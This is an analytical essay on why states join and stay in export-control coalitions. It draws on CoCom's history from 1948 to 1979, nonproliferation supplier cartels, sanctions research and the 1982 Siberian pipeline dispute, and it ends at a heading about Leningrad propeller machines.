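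The companies' own estimates also suggest a smaller effect. The companies blamed the arms rules for $588 million a year in lost sales from 2003 to 2006. American satellite revenue fell from an average of $6.6 billion a year in 1996–98 to $4.2 billion in 2002–06, while world revenue stayed at about $10 billion. The reported losses equal about a quarter of that fall. This share may be too high, since the companies wanted looser rules and counted other space products, or too low, since it leaves out customers who never approached an American supplier. European governments were also investing directly in their own manufacturers, and a slump in telecommunications hit American firms especially hard. The rules probably explain a substantial minority of the fall.

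The United States refused only about 1 per cent of licence applications, and the companies mainly blamed delays for these lost sales. They needed government approval before they could discuss technical details with a foreign customer, and the average wait rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. Washington later planned to move many space products back to lighter controls, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) describes.

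*Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* (2022), a study from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found that the satellite controls delayed rivals but did not stop them. It also found that such controls work better when production is concentrated in a few places. Chip-tool makers have fewer alternatives to American technology than satellite makers had, so American leverage over them should last longer.

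The earlier supplier example shows how declining leverage can end compliance. With a sale worth 10, later losses of 9 and an even chance of punishment, any penalty above 2 was enough to deter the sale. Suppose the penalty starts at 4 and shrinks by a fifth each year as the supplier replaces American parts. After three years it is 2.05, which is still just enough. After four years it is 1.64, and the government allows the sale.

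A coalition held together by pressure may fail sooner than this timetable suggests. The later losses of 9 assume that the coalition would otherwise last indefinitely. If members expect it to fail in the fourth year, they have less to lose by cheating now. Consent can instead raise the value the supplier places on the coalition. If that value rises from 1 to 1.2 a year, the supplier's later losses rise to 10.8 and it refuses the sale even with no penalty for selling.

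### The limits of inducement

A leading state can also offer its partners incentives to cooperate. The National Academies panel thought that many governments outside CoCom, especially neutral ones outside Europe, were unlikely to help without some inducement. It suggested easier American licensing, a shorter control list and lighter re-export rules, all of which would require little sacrifice from the United States.

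Larger sacrifices require larger rewards. With no penalty, the supplier in the example needs a reward of more than 1 to refuse the sale worth 10, but more than 11 to refuse one worth 20. Sometimes the leader rewards suppliers by weakening the controls. The Biden administration gave Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan waivers to send restricted technology, below the most advanced level, to their factories in China. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the administration put the coalition's unity ahead of the embargo's effectiveness.

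One payment may not be enough either. If the buyer comes back every year, the supplier is tempted to sell every year, and a government that has already received its reward has no further reason to refuse. The leader has to keep paying, each time only after checking that the supplier complied.

Rewards can also encourage states to threaten to defect. Suppose a coalition has ten members and only two would sell without a reward. Paying those two slightly more than 1 each would cost the leader a little over 2. But the leader can't easily tell which governments are tempted, so the other eight have a reason to claim to be. Paying all ten would cost more than 10. There is little direct evidence of this in export-control coalitions. The nearest parallel is the spread of exception requests in CoCom, where members saw others getting permission to sell and asked for the same.

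The last seller outside the coalition can demand the highest price. The National Academies panel, which generally favoured cooperation over American pressure, recognised that a country might choose to remain "an island of unrestricted trading activity". The panel thought coalition members could prevent this only by strictly controlling their own exports to that country.

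## The case that shared interests decide, and how to test the three views

The cases for pressure and for consent both make a coalition's survival depend on what the leading state does. A third view is that its partners' circumstances matter more. However the leader approaches it, a government will probably cooperate if it fears the target, can afford to lose the trade and knows that refusing to sell will keep the technology out of the target's hands. A government that doesn't fear the target and depends on its market will look for a way to avoid the controls, even if the leader has threatened or paid it.

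In the earlier example, the supplier refused a sale worth 10 without any penalty once it valued the coalition at 1.2 a year instead of 1. On the interests view, that increase comes mainly from fear of the target, which rises after an invasion and fades in quieter years, whatever the leader does. Dependence on the target makes the supplier less willing to refuse. Suppose the target responds to a refusal by withholding minerals, which costs the supplier 3. Refusing then costs 13 instead of 10, so the supplier must value the coalition at about 1.44 a year before it will refuse.

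A shared interest here means that a government already wants to keep the technology from the target before anyone has threatened or paid it. Under a broader definition, the view that shared interests decide could never be proven wrong, because even a government that gives in to a threat is following its interests if the penalty would hurt it more.

Even a real shared interest may not be enough. Three sellers can all want to deny a rival some machine while each hopes the other two will give up the sales. This is less of a problem when very few states make the technology. A sole supplier knows that its own sale would defeat the controls, and two or three suppliers can watch each other fairly easily.

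### The Cold War allies and today's

*Hard Then, Harder Now* compares the conditions for cooperation under CoCom with those for the present controls on China. One condition is as good as it was, because the United States and its closest allies still dominate the advanced technology. But Lind and Mastanduno think three others are worse: fear of the target, trade with it, and the institutions that coordinate the controls.

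CoCom's members belonged to military alliances against the Soviet Union, and crises over Berlin, Cuba and the Middle East kept reminding them of the danger of war. Today's suppliers see China in different ways. Japan has a territorial dispute with China and has moved closer to Washington. South Korea and Taiwan worry about provoking China and getting caught in a war between it and the United States. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct Chinese threat, and NATO's growing concern about China comes largely from Chinese support for Russia.

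Trade with the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies made up at most 10 per cent of CoCom members' trade. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. These facts aren't directly comparable, because a country's largest partner may still account for a modest share of its trade. National totals can also hide how much particular firms depend on a foreign market. A technology executive told Lind and Mastanduno, "There's no alternative for the China market." CoCom's members clashed over Soviet trade despite its small share, partly because some of their companies relied on Soviet orders.

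China can also retaliate in ways the Soviet Union could not. It supplies most of the world's graphite, gallium, germanium and antimony, and has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to American controls. It has warned South Korea that the country would lose access to Chinese rare earths if it sent American military contractors equipment that relies on them.

CoCom's members met regularly, and each decision applied to all of them at once. Washington now negotiates with one government at a time. It announced its chip controls before its partners did, and Chinese firms used the gap to stockpile chips, lithography machines and chemicals. Governments can choose to create institutions, unlike fear and trade. But Lind and Mastanduno advise against a new CoCom, because it would make governments choose openly between the United States and China, and some, perhaps including South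 Korea, might decline to join. If they are right, divided interests are part of the reason there is no such institution.

Comparing two coalitions can't show how much each condition matters, because fear, trade and institutions all differ between them. CoCom's members also quarrelled often, even though they shared an enemy and traded little with it. A good deal still depended on American methods, despite the members' common fear.

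### When rivals want the same restraint

Fear of a common enemy can't hold together an agreement that includes the enemy. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) explains how the United States and the Soviet Union restrained other states despite their rivalry. It combines two familiar accounts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as a grand bargain that most states accepted willingly and as a cartel that the superpowers enforced.

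In Coe and Vaynman's model, most states comply because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. A few "spoilers" want nuclear weapons anyway, and the superpowers have to coerce them. This works only if the superpowers act together. If Washington alone punished a spoiler, it would bear the whole burden, and Moscow could take advantage of the quarrel.

Even together, the superpowers can coerce only a few states. Suppose coercing each spoiler takes 5 units of resources and they will commit no more than 40. They can coerce eight spoilers but not twenty, so the policy depends on nearly all other states complying voluntarily. Coercing the few also helps keep the rest willing. As the historian Hal Brands notes in a review forum on this research, *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a state has less reason to seek the bomb if it expects the great powers to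 stop others from getting one.

Coe and Vaynman found support for their predictions in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it. They traced the superpowers' interest in restraint to the trouble France caused within NATO, and China caused Moscow, after acquiring the bomb. Leopoldo Nuti, another historian in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, doubted that these allies were decisive. He gave more weight to Soviet worries about West Germany and to the Soviet Union gradually reaching nuclear parity, which left both superpowers vulnerable and eager to stabilise Europe. Both explanations rest on self-interest. Francis Gavin, introducing Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues' *Forum, No. 8* (2015), wrote that the superpowers colluded out of "shared national interest", not for any noble goal.

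Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, asked when great powers can restrain the sellers of nuclear technology. When several suppliers compete for market share, a buyer can use that competition to bargain over both price and safeguards, the inspections and rules meant to keep civilian equipment out of weapons programmes. A supplier with a reputation for strictness may lose the contract. The great powers can limit this competition by organising a cartel. Its members generally refuse to sell plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and they sell reactors only under safeguards.

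Gheorghe argued that such cartels fail when great powers are intense rivals, because each has reasons to undermine the other. Coordination also becomes harder as the number of great powers grows. She therefore expected nuclear weapons to spread fastest among several hostile great powers and slowest when a single state dominates.

The historical pattern broadly fits. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, which she classes as a period of intense rivalry. Two more acquired them between 1975 and 1990, after the United States and the Soviet Union had begun working together on the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1991 to 2014, when the United States was the only superpower, North Korea acquired the bomb and South Africa gave its weapons up.

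The slowdown after 1974 is less striking if we exclude the two superpowers, which were never likely to stop themselves. Five other states acquired the bomb in the first 30 years, or one every six years, compared with one every eight years in the next period. The sharp fall in sales of enrichment and plutonium plants after 1975 is better support for Gheorghe's argument. Many states also tried and failed to acquire the bomb. In the book *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe counts more than thirty that have sought it.

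But intense rivalry has not always prevented cooperation. *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) describes how the superpowers began sharing nuclear technology with their own allies in the 1950s and soon after worked together to create the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was to place safeguards on such help. Washington and Moscow also agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Gheorghe classes all these years as a time of intense rivalry.

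Rivalry can therefore strengthen a supplier coalition and weaken a restraint agreement. It gave the United States and its allies a reason to form CoCom, but it makes rules that need the rival's help harder to agree on and enforce. Coe and Vaynman's model covers a world with two superpowers. Julia Macdonald, a political scientist in the same review forum, asked whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did, and Coe and Vaynman left the question open.

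### What the record hides

The most effective threats of sanctions often leave the least evidence, and *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) explains why. Suppose a government would lose 8 from sanctions but only 5 by giving in. If it believes the threat, it gives in at once and nobody imposes sanctions. If it would instead lose 12 by giving in, it will refuse. A state that foresees this refusal has little reason to make the threat, since sanctions would hurt its own economy too.

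If both sides knew all this and could strike any bargain, every threat would succeed and nobody would impose sanctions. Governments do impose them, usually because one side has misjudged the other's resolve, neither trusts the other to keep a bargain, or the demand leaves no room for compromise. Open punishment is therefore most common where a threat has already failed.

Governments also have reasons to hide threats that worked. The state that gave in doesn't want to look weak, and the state that made the threat may not want to embarrass an ally. In the standard collection of sanctions cases at the time, only 5 of 116 had ended with a threat. Drezner therefore turned to American disputes over trade, labour standards and environmental rules, where formal procedures put the threats on record.

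| How the dispute ended | Disputes | Significant concessions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat only | 135 | 90 | 67% |
| Sanctions imposed | 60 | 25 | 42% |
| All disputes | 195 | 115 | 59% |

Counting only the sanctions that Washington imposed would lower the success rate from 59 per cent to 42. The disputes that reached the sanctions stage were probably harder to settle, so the table doesn't show that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them. The gap was also less certain in trade disputes, where it narrowly missed even a lenient test of statistical significance. Drezner acknowledged that the bias might go in the opposite direction if governments often avoid making threats they expect to fail. Still, his cases resemble coalition-building in one useful respect, because Washington was pressing other governments to change their own laws and enforce them.

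Coercion also tends to fall on the states least likely to give in. In *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion*, Drezner (1998) argued that a government is more willing to coerce a state if it expects frequent conflict with that state. But the targeted state then has a strong reason to resist, because conceding now would weaken it in the next dispute.

Rewards can look better than they are for the opposite reason. Suppose a leading state approaches ten suppliers. It offers trade benefits to six that already want to join and threatens the other four, two of which give in. The rewards seem to have worked every time and the threats only half the time, but only the threats added members. A leader may also describe something it would have provided anyway as a reward. Dane Swango, whose work Gavin and colleagues discuss, argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's promise of civilian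 nuclear cooperation largely continued existing American policy.

The interests view is open to a different error. If a researcher treats joining a coalition as evidence that a government felt threatened, interests will appear to explain every case. Evidence that the government felt threatened has to come from other sources, such as defence plans or internal assessments written before the negotiations began.

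### Three questions for every case

The test is whether the state would have complied without the pressure or reward. The best evidence is what its government was doing before anyone approached it. If it was already drafting similar controls or refusing similar sales, that supports the interests view, although it may have been responding to a threat it anticipated. A change of course after a believable threat supports the pressure view, and a change after the leader offered better terms supports the consent view.

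Did compliance outlast the pressure or reward? The three views differ most clearly when one condition changes and the others stay the same.

| What changes | If pressure decides | If consent decides | If shared interests decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties weaken, but members still fear the target | Compliance falls | Compliance holds | Compliance holds |
| Members stop fearing the target, but penalties and terms stay the same | Compliance holds | Compliance holds for a time, through habit and legal obligation | Compliance falls |
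| The leader turns from negotiation to threats, but members' fear of the target stays the same | Compliance holds or improves | Members enforce the rules less carefully | Little changes |

Such clean comparisons are rare. A leading state may relax its penalties because it no longer fears the target, and its partners may have lost that fear too. Comparing members can then be more useful than tracking changes over time. If two suppliers face the same danger and have similar trade with the target, but the leader threatens only one of them, a difference in their conduct is more likely to come from the leader's threat.

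A test of the three views has to consider how much the rules demanded. A promise to refuse sales that no company wanted to make is consistent with all three, however long it lasts. Suppose instead that a government gave up a large market and kept refusing those sales for years after its fear of the target had faded and the leader had lost the means to punish it. Neither pressure nor shared interest would easily explain that, so the case for consent would be much stronger.

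## How CoCom was assembled and held, 1948 to 1979

CoCom is a useful first case because the United States had enormous leverage over its members when they joined and much less later. In 1949 Western Europe was rebuilding with money from the Marshall Plan, the American recovery programme. American aid fell steeply after 1955, yet CoCom lasted until 1994. If the threat of losing aid had been all that held it together, it should have ended much sooner.

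### From an American list to a committee in Paris

The United States imposed strict controls on its own trade with communist countries in 1948 and asked Western European governments to match them. It gave them two lists. List 1A contained military goods and advanced technology, which it wanted to ban, and list 1B contained goods of general industrial importance, which it wanted to limit. By early 1950, list 1A had 167 items and list 1B about 300, according to Mastanduno's *Trade as a strategic weapon* (1988).

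Western Europe had more to lose from these controls than the United States did. American officials estimated that Western Europe would need to import $5–6 billion of goods from Eastern Europe during the Marshall Plan and export about as much in return. Norway, Denmark and Belgium, which Germany had recently occupied, worried most about the military risks of economic warfare.

Britain did much of the early persuading. In January 1949, at Britain's suggestion, the French government held an informal meeting in Paris with Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland. The British and French thought the others would speak less freely in front of Americans, so no Americans attended. Siegbert (1949), an American aid official in London, reported that the British urged everyone to treat the 1A goods as a matter of common security. They circulated a draft list covering 101 of the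 161 items then on the American list. France agreed that each country should settle its own list in consultation with Washington. Some governments wanted to use the American list only as guidance, and others avoided any commitment.

But the Americans were also pressing the British. Siegbert, of the Economic Cooperation Administration, which distributed Marshall aid, began his report by saying his office had been urging Britain to control the agreed items. By July Britain was stopping most exports of 1A goods to Eastern Europe, according to Noel-Baker's *Control of Exports of Strategic Materials to Communist China* (1949).

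The allies agreed on CoCom's structure in November 1949, and it began work on 1 January 1950, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress. The first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, and Portugal, Japan, Greece and Turkey had joined by 1953. The members signed no treaty and probably never put their agreement in writing. Delegates met secretly in Paris, and their decisions had to be unanimous because none was legally binding. The secrecy helped governments stay in CoCom when opposition at home or conflicts with their own laws might otherwise have forced them to leave.

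CoCom kept separate lists for arms, atomic materials and industrial goods, and most of the arguments were about the industrial list. That list had three parts: goods that members would not sell without CoCom's permission, goods they could sell in limited quantities, and goods they could sell as long as they monitored how the buyer used them.

### The threat to cut off aid

In April 1950 the US commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, suggested that Washington might withhold economic and military aid to make its allies' export controls as strict as its own. American companies had been complaining that European competitors could sell goods that they could not. The State Department objected. In Thompson's *NSC review of export controls and security policy*, the department argued that the allies had cooperated so far mainly because they saw a common interest in security. If they cooperated only because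 of threats, their enforcement would be "negligent and ineffective". The allies already had some reason to feel threatened, because the talks on export controls had begun as part of the Marshall Plan. Averell Harriman, who represented the plan in Europe, had since recommended separating the talks from it.

The State Department's own plan also involved some pressure. In October 1950 it proposed to finish the negotiations and then refuse to send allies certain strategic goods unless they stopped selling identical ones to the Soviet bloc. The department's study, in Lay (1950), *East-West Trade*, presented this as a precaution against an ally buying an American machine and selling a similar one of its own to the East. The department thought it would be "unjustified coercion" to use such refusals to change an ally's policy on exports unrelated to its American imports. Allies may not have seen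 a difference between the two uses. Mastanduno still concludes that the State Department's opposition to coercion became American policy.

Congress wanted a firmer threat, and in 1951 it passed the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act after Representative Laurie Battle of Alabama. The act forbade military, economic and financial aid to any country that knowingly let listed goods go to the Soviet bloc. For goods other than arms and atomic materials, the president could continue the aid if stopping it "would clearly be detrimental to the security of the United States". Some senators had wanted to deny him this discretion.

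No president cut off aid under the Battle Act. In August 1953 Dwight Eisenhower used its waiver for France, West Germany, Norway and Britain, and again for a group of countries the following March. According to the Foreign Operations Administration's *East-West Trade Trends* (1954), countries receiving aid knowingly allowed about $15 million of listed goods to go to the bloc in 1952 and 1953. They had agreed to 74 per cent of these shipments before the Act's lists took effect, so new sales came to about $4 million. Non-communist countries together exported $2.7 billion of goods to the bloc in those two years.

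The small number of forbidden sales could mean that the threat worked or that the allies had little wish to make them. The sales that did go ahead suggest that governments didn't take the threat very seriously. American aid to Western Europe came to $4.1 billion in 1953. Even a 1 per cent chance of losing it all would have meant an expected loss of $41 million, far more than anyone could earn from about $2 million of new sales a year. In the supplier formula, the penalty p was huge, but its probability q must have been close to zero.

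When an ally wanted to sell a listed item, CoCom could approve an exception, which the U.S. president could then cite as grounds for continuing aid. The State Department reported these sales to Congress by country, product and value, and the Office of Technology Assessment thought the publicity may have deterred others.

### What the archives changed

The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson wrote the first comprehensive book on CoCom, *Western Economic Warfare*, in 1968. His comparison of American aid with East-West trade became the main evidence that the United States had coerced its allies into joining.

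| $ million | 1949 | 1951 | 1953 | 1955 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economic aid to Western Europe | 6,276 | 2,268 | 1,265 | 464 |
| US military aid to Western Europe | – | 605 | 2,867 | 1,541 |
| Western European exports to Eastern Europe | 832 | 746 | 791 | 1,100 |
| Western European imports from Eastern Europe | 1,012 | 1,010 | 909 | 1,358 |

In 1949 Marshall aid was worth more than seven times Western Europe's exports to the East. The Office of Technology Assessment used this comparison to argue that American economic leverage had created CoCom and held it together in its early years. A later history, *Economic Statecraft during the Cold War*, says that European countries had to impose export bans similar to America's to keep their Marshall aid.

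The figures show what the United States could have taken away, but not whether it threatened to do so. Adler-Karlsson wrote when nearly all the relevant documents were still secret, and historians who later read them found a good deal more bargaining than he had. Jackson's *The Economic Cold War* (2001) draws on British and American archives to describe repeated clashes between the two governments, which had different commercial interests and views of the Soviet Union. In a review of the book, Milward (2002) wrote that the archives showed embargo decisions were "genuinely collective", with Britain surprisingly influential as an intermediary. He added that governments did not enforce embargoes that threatened Europe's growth, because American security depended on that growth.

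The Korean War, which began in June 1950, helps separate the effect of aid from the effect of fear, because the allies accepted much stricter controls when they had less aid to lose. CoCom's embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 in November 1951, while annual American aid fell from $6.3 billion to $2.9 billion.

Mastanduno attributes much of this change to the war. Before it, American officials had tried with little success to persuade the allies to put rearmament ahead of economic recovery. The attack on South Korea made Western Europeans fear that the Soviet Union might attack them too, and they became more willing to restrict trade. Jackson treats the 1950 extension of the embargo as a compromise, since Britain and the United States still disagreed about how far it should go. Førland (1991), in *'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'*, points out that governments convinced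 of Soviet aggression should logically have stopped all trade with the East. He thinks Western Europeans kept trading because they feared the political and economic consequences of stopping.

The comparison between aid and the list is imperfect because Congress threatened to cut aid more openly during the war, and a single item on the list could cover a little trade or a lot. Still, aid threats alone seem unlikely to have built CoCom, since Britain had accepted nearly two-thirds of the American 1A list by January 1949 and was recruiting its neighbours. American aid probably made Britain and others move faster and further than they would have on their own, though nobody can say by how much.

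### Pressure on the neutrals

Sweden and Switzerland show the effect of pressure more clearly. Both made many of the goods on CoCom's lists but refused to join because they were neutral. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) traces what happened next through American, British, Swedish, Finnish and CoCom archives.

In October 1950 Sweden agreed not to re-export Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The United States also wanted Sweden to restrict exports of Swedish-made goods, and began to limit and delay sales of strategic materials to Sweden. In June 1951 the Swedish government gave an unofficial assurance that it would avoid selling strategic goods to the Soviet bloc where possible. Switzerland first agreed to hold its strategic exports to the level of 1949–50. This satisfied Britain and France, but the United States blocked many Swiss purchases of essential goods until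 Switzerland agreed in July 1951 to limit many strategic exports further.

Both governments offered some concessions before the Americans blocked supplies and more afterwards, so American pressure seems to explain the later concessions. Even then, Swiss controls remained looser than CoCom's. A British official suspected that the Swiss were also "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians", which may explain their first offer.

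Pressure had less effect on Finland, which bordered the Soviet Union and traded heavily with it. Finnish officials helped stop the re-export of Western goods, but refused to stop sales of Finnish-made tankers and copper.

### The bargain of 1954

By early 1954 the fighting in Korea had stopped and European companies wanted more trade with the East. In March the British government proposed large cuts to CoCom's lists. Gleason (1954), deputy executive secretary of the US National Security Council, recorded that the Council agreed in April that it would have to accept looser controls on less strategic goods. In return, Washington wanted an agreement in CoCom to improve enforcement. In a telegram published by the Office of the Historian (1954), the State Department said that the date of the cuts would depend on that agreement and on the situation in Indochina.

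The cuts took effect in August. Mastanduno gives the numbers of items before and after.

| Industrial list | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | 270 | 167 |
| Quantity limits | 80 | 23 |
| Monitoring only | 124 | 62 |
| Total | 474 | 252 |

Peter Thorneycroft, the British trade minister, gave Parliament slightly different figures, according to Hansard (1954): a cut from about 250 items to 170 for the embargo and from 90 to 20 for the quantity limits. In return, members that had let goods pass through their territory to the bloc agreed to control this traffic. The N.Z. Press Association's *Trade with Soviet* reported that the United States also cut its own list from about 1,450 items to 787.

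Washington was still giving Western Europe $2.9 billion in aid that year, so it had the means to resist, but it accepted fewer controls in exchange for better enforcement of the rest, much as the advocates of consent would recommend. The previous December, Eisenhower had said that coercing other free nations would be "a mark of the imperialist rather than of the leader". Such public statements are weak evidence by themselves, but this one matched what his government did a few months later.

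### The stricter list for China

The United States banned all exports to China in December 1950, after Chinese troops entered the Korean War. Its allies did not go that far, but in January 1952 they adopted tighter controls on China than on the Soviet Union. Officials called the gap the "China differential", and a separate China Committee, known as ChinCom, managed it.

Britain had been reluctant from the start. Gray writes in *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* that in 1949 British negotiators feared for Hong Kong and for British investments in China. They would limit exports of high military value only if other suppliers did the same. Japan potentially had more to lose. By American estimates, China had historically bought 18 per cent of Japan's exports and supplied 25 per cent of its imports. In 1952, under what Gray calls "intense pressure" from the US defence secretary, a Japanese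 official promised that Japan would follow American embargoes, which went beyond ChinCom's. Japan was just emerging from American occupation and relied on the United States for its defence, so its position was very different from Britain's.

The July 1953 armistice in Korea removed the main reason for treating China more harshly than the Soviet bloc. The differential was also weak in practice because the Soviet bloc could buy goods from the West and send them on to China. When Thorneycroft announced the 1954 cuts, a government backbencher told him it was "quite meaningless" to deny China goods that the Soviet Union could buy. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957* records that by December 1955 Britain had decided to reduce its China controls without waiting for the others.

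In May 1957 Britain announced that it would apply the same export controls to China as to the Soviet Union. Most other members followed, and ChinCom stopped operating as a separate body. In June the American Joint Chiefs of Staff expressed "grave concern" that the allies were treating collective security as a commercial question. But the United States did not cut off aid. It kept its own embargo on China until 1971 while its allies expanded their trade. Japan's trade with China rose from $4.4 million in 1952 to $454 million in 1965, despite a suspension in between.

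The Battle Act was still in force in 1957, with the same formal penalty, but the allies had become less afraid of China, and for most of them that was enough reason to relax their controls on trade with it. American aid had also fallen by then, which may have made the decision easier. Weaker American leverage can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same governments kept their controls on the Soviet Union, which they still considered dangerous.

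### After the aid

CoCom cut its embargo list for the Soviet bloc again in 1958, from 181 items to 118. The list then stabilised, with 161 items in 1965 and 149 in 1976. A member could override a CoCom decision by declaring that its national interest required a sale, but according to a State Department official, this had happened only about 12 times in 30 years. Members could also avoid a refusal by not submitting a sale to CoCom. Britain, for example, first raised its proposed sale of Harrier jets to China directly with other governments.

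Compliance therefore outlasted the aid, but the United States still had other leverage. European firms needed American permission to re-export American goods, and West Germany depended on American protection. In November 1962 Washington used NATO to seek an embargo on large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany, the most dependent ally, made its companies cancel contracts they had already signed. Britain, Italy and Japan were free to go on selling similar pipe, which made West Germany's sacrifice largely pointless. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to make more of its own pipe.

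The Office of Technology Assessment published the results of members' requests for exceptions to the embargo for four years in the 1970s.

| Year | Requests | From the United States | Approved | Rejected | Withdrawn | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 (41%) | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 (44%) | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 (43%) | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
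| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 (39%) | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

CoCom approved 98 per cent of the requests it decided. The United States made about 42 per cent of requests over the four years. Its share of approvals was usually higher, at 49 per cent for 1971–75 and 48 per cent for 1978. One reason was that American companies led the world in computers, which made up 63 per cent of the value of approved exceptions in 1977. None of the 101 rejected requests was American, and the United States objected to 30 of the 31 that failed in 1977. American exporters needed their own government's approval before their requests reached Paris, which may help explain why none failed there.

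The approval rate makes CoCom look more lenient than it was. Officials had little reason to submit a request that was sure to fail, and the rejected deals tended to be larger. In 1976 CoCom approved sales worth $162 million and rejected sales worth $24 million, or 13 per cent of the total value of the requests it decided. Governments withdrew another 36 requests worth $187 million. The tables don't record why, and some of those deals may have collapsed for commercial reasons. Still, the value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation.

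When the Office of Technology Assessment asked officials and business people in Europe and Japan whether things would be different without CoCom, the general answer was "yes, but not much". The West German, French and Japanese governments said they would restrict military exports anyway, though the Europeans would probably have loosened their controls on dual-use industrial goods. The Soviet Union also had few exports with which to pay for Western technology, so the allies lost fewer sales than the length of the list might suggest. The interviews were informal, and officials may have found it easier to praise their own restraint than to credit American influence. If they were broadly right, CoCom's rules for arms required little of its members by 1979 beyond what they would have done anyway, while its rules for computers and other dual-use goods required more.

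CoCom soon became stricter, even though the United States had no aid to threaten to withhold. In 1979 Congress repealed the Battle Act, and in December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States stopped licensing technology exports to the Soviet Union. The other CoCom members then agreed not to propose exceptions for exports to the Soviet Union while the occupation continued, according to Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* (1991).

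## American penalties on allied firms in 1982 and 1987

The United States and its European allies tightened CoCom's rules in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but within two years they were openly in dispute. In 1982 Washington penalised European companies for supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Their governments told them to keep supplying it, and Washington withdrew the penalties. In 1987 Washington threatened a Japanese and a Norwegian company with penalties for selling machine tools to the Soviet Union, and both governments tightened their export controls. One explanation for the difference is that the machine-tool sales broke a CoCom rule that Japan and Norway had accepted, whereas the European governments had never agreed to stop supplying the pipeline.

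### The Siberian gas pipeline

In the early 1980s West European companies had contracts to equip a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. According to the CIA's *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* (1982), their governments wanted it because the gas was a fairly cheap substitute for uncertain supplies of Middle Eastern oil, the orders eased unemployment, and they hoped trade would make the Soviet Union behave more responsibly. American critics, including the Heritage Foundation in *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982), warned that Europe would come to depend on Soviet gas. The European Community (1982) replied that even at full flow, in 1990, the gas would supply less than 4 per cent of its energy.

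Poland's government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. President Reagan held the Soviet Union partly responsible and banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to it from 30 December. The ban stopped General Electric from exporting the rotors that European firms needed for the pipeline's compressors, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). But the ban covered only goods and technology of American origin. Commerce Department specialists thought that blocking or delaying the pipeline would also require controls on the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and on some foreign-made products, according to an options paper, *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30 1981 Sanctions*. In June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries and to foreign firms that used American technology under licence.

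The extension applied to contracts that AEG-Kanis of West Germany, John Brown of Britain and Nuovo Pignone of Italy had already signed. All three relied on General Electric's technology, and Washington had a legal argument against them. According to another Congressional Research Service (1982) paper, contracts to license American technology abroad had since the early 1950s required the foreign company to follow US regulations when it sold the resulting products to other countries. The companies had therefore promised to obey American rules in general, but their governments had not accepted the extension.

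The French government ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors, and in late August a French freighter left Le Havre with three of them. The newspaper report *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S* describes how the United States responded by cutting off American goods and technology to Dresser France and to Creusot-Loire, a main contractor for the pipeline. Britain, West Germany and Italy also told their companies to proceed, and the Department of Commerce (1982) issued orders against firms in those countries too. British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend."

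Washington carried out this threat, unlike its threat in the 1950s to cut off aid. In the supplier formula, the chance of punishment, q, was close to 1, and Thatcher acknowledged that the penalties on British companies were heavy. Allied governments still refused to give in. They had little reason to protect a rule they had rejected, so v, the later loss from breaking it, was close to zero. The CIA reported that West Europeans were deeply angry about the American decision, especially because it applied outside the United States and to contracts already signed.

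Reagan lifted both the December and the June measures in November 1982. He announced that, in return, the allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other energy sources. They would also strengthen controls on strategic goods and work to coordinate their export credits. Thatcher welcomed the "successful conclusion" of the talks (Hansard, 1982), but France denied being party to any agreement.

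The promise about gas was temporary and didn't affect the existing pipeline contracts. The allies did strengthen their controls on strategic goods. By 1985 CoCom had added some machine tools, dry docks, chipmaking equipment and software to its list, according to the National Academies panel. But the pipeline penalties probably contributed little to these additions, because CoCom's members had begun reviewing the list in January 1982, five months before Reagan extended the ban. Washington therefore gained few concessions that it wasn't already likely to get.

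### Propeller machines for a Leningrad shipyard

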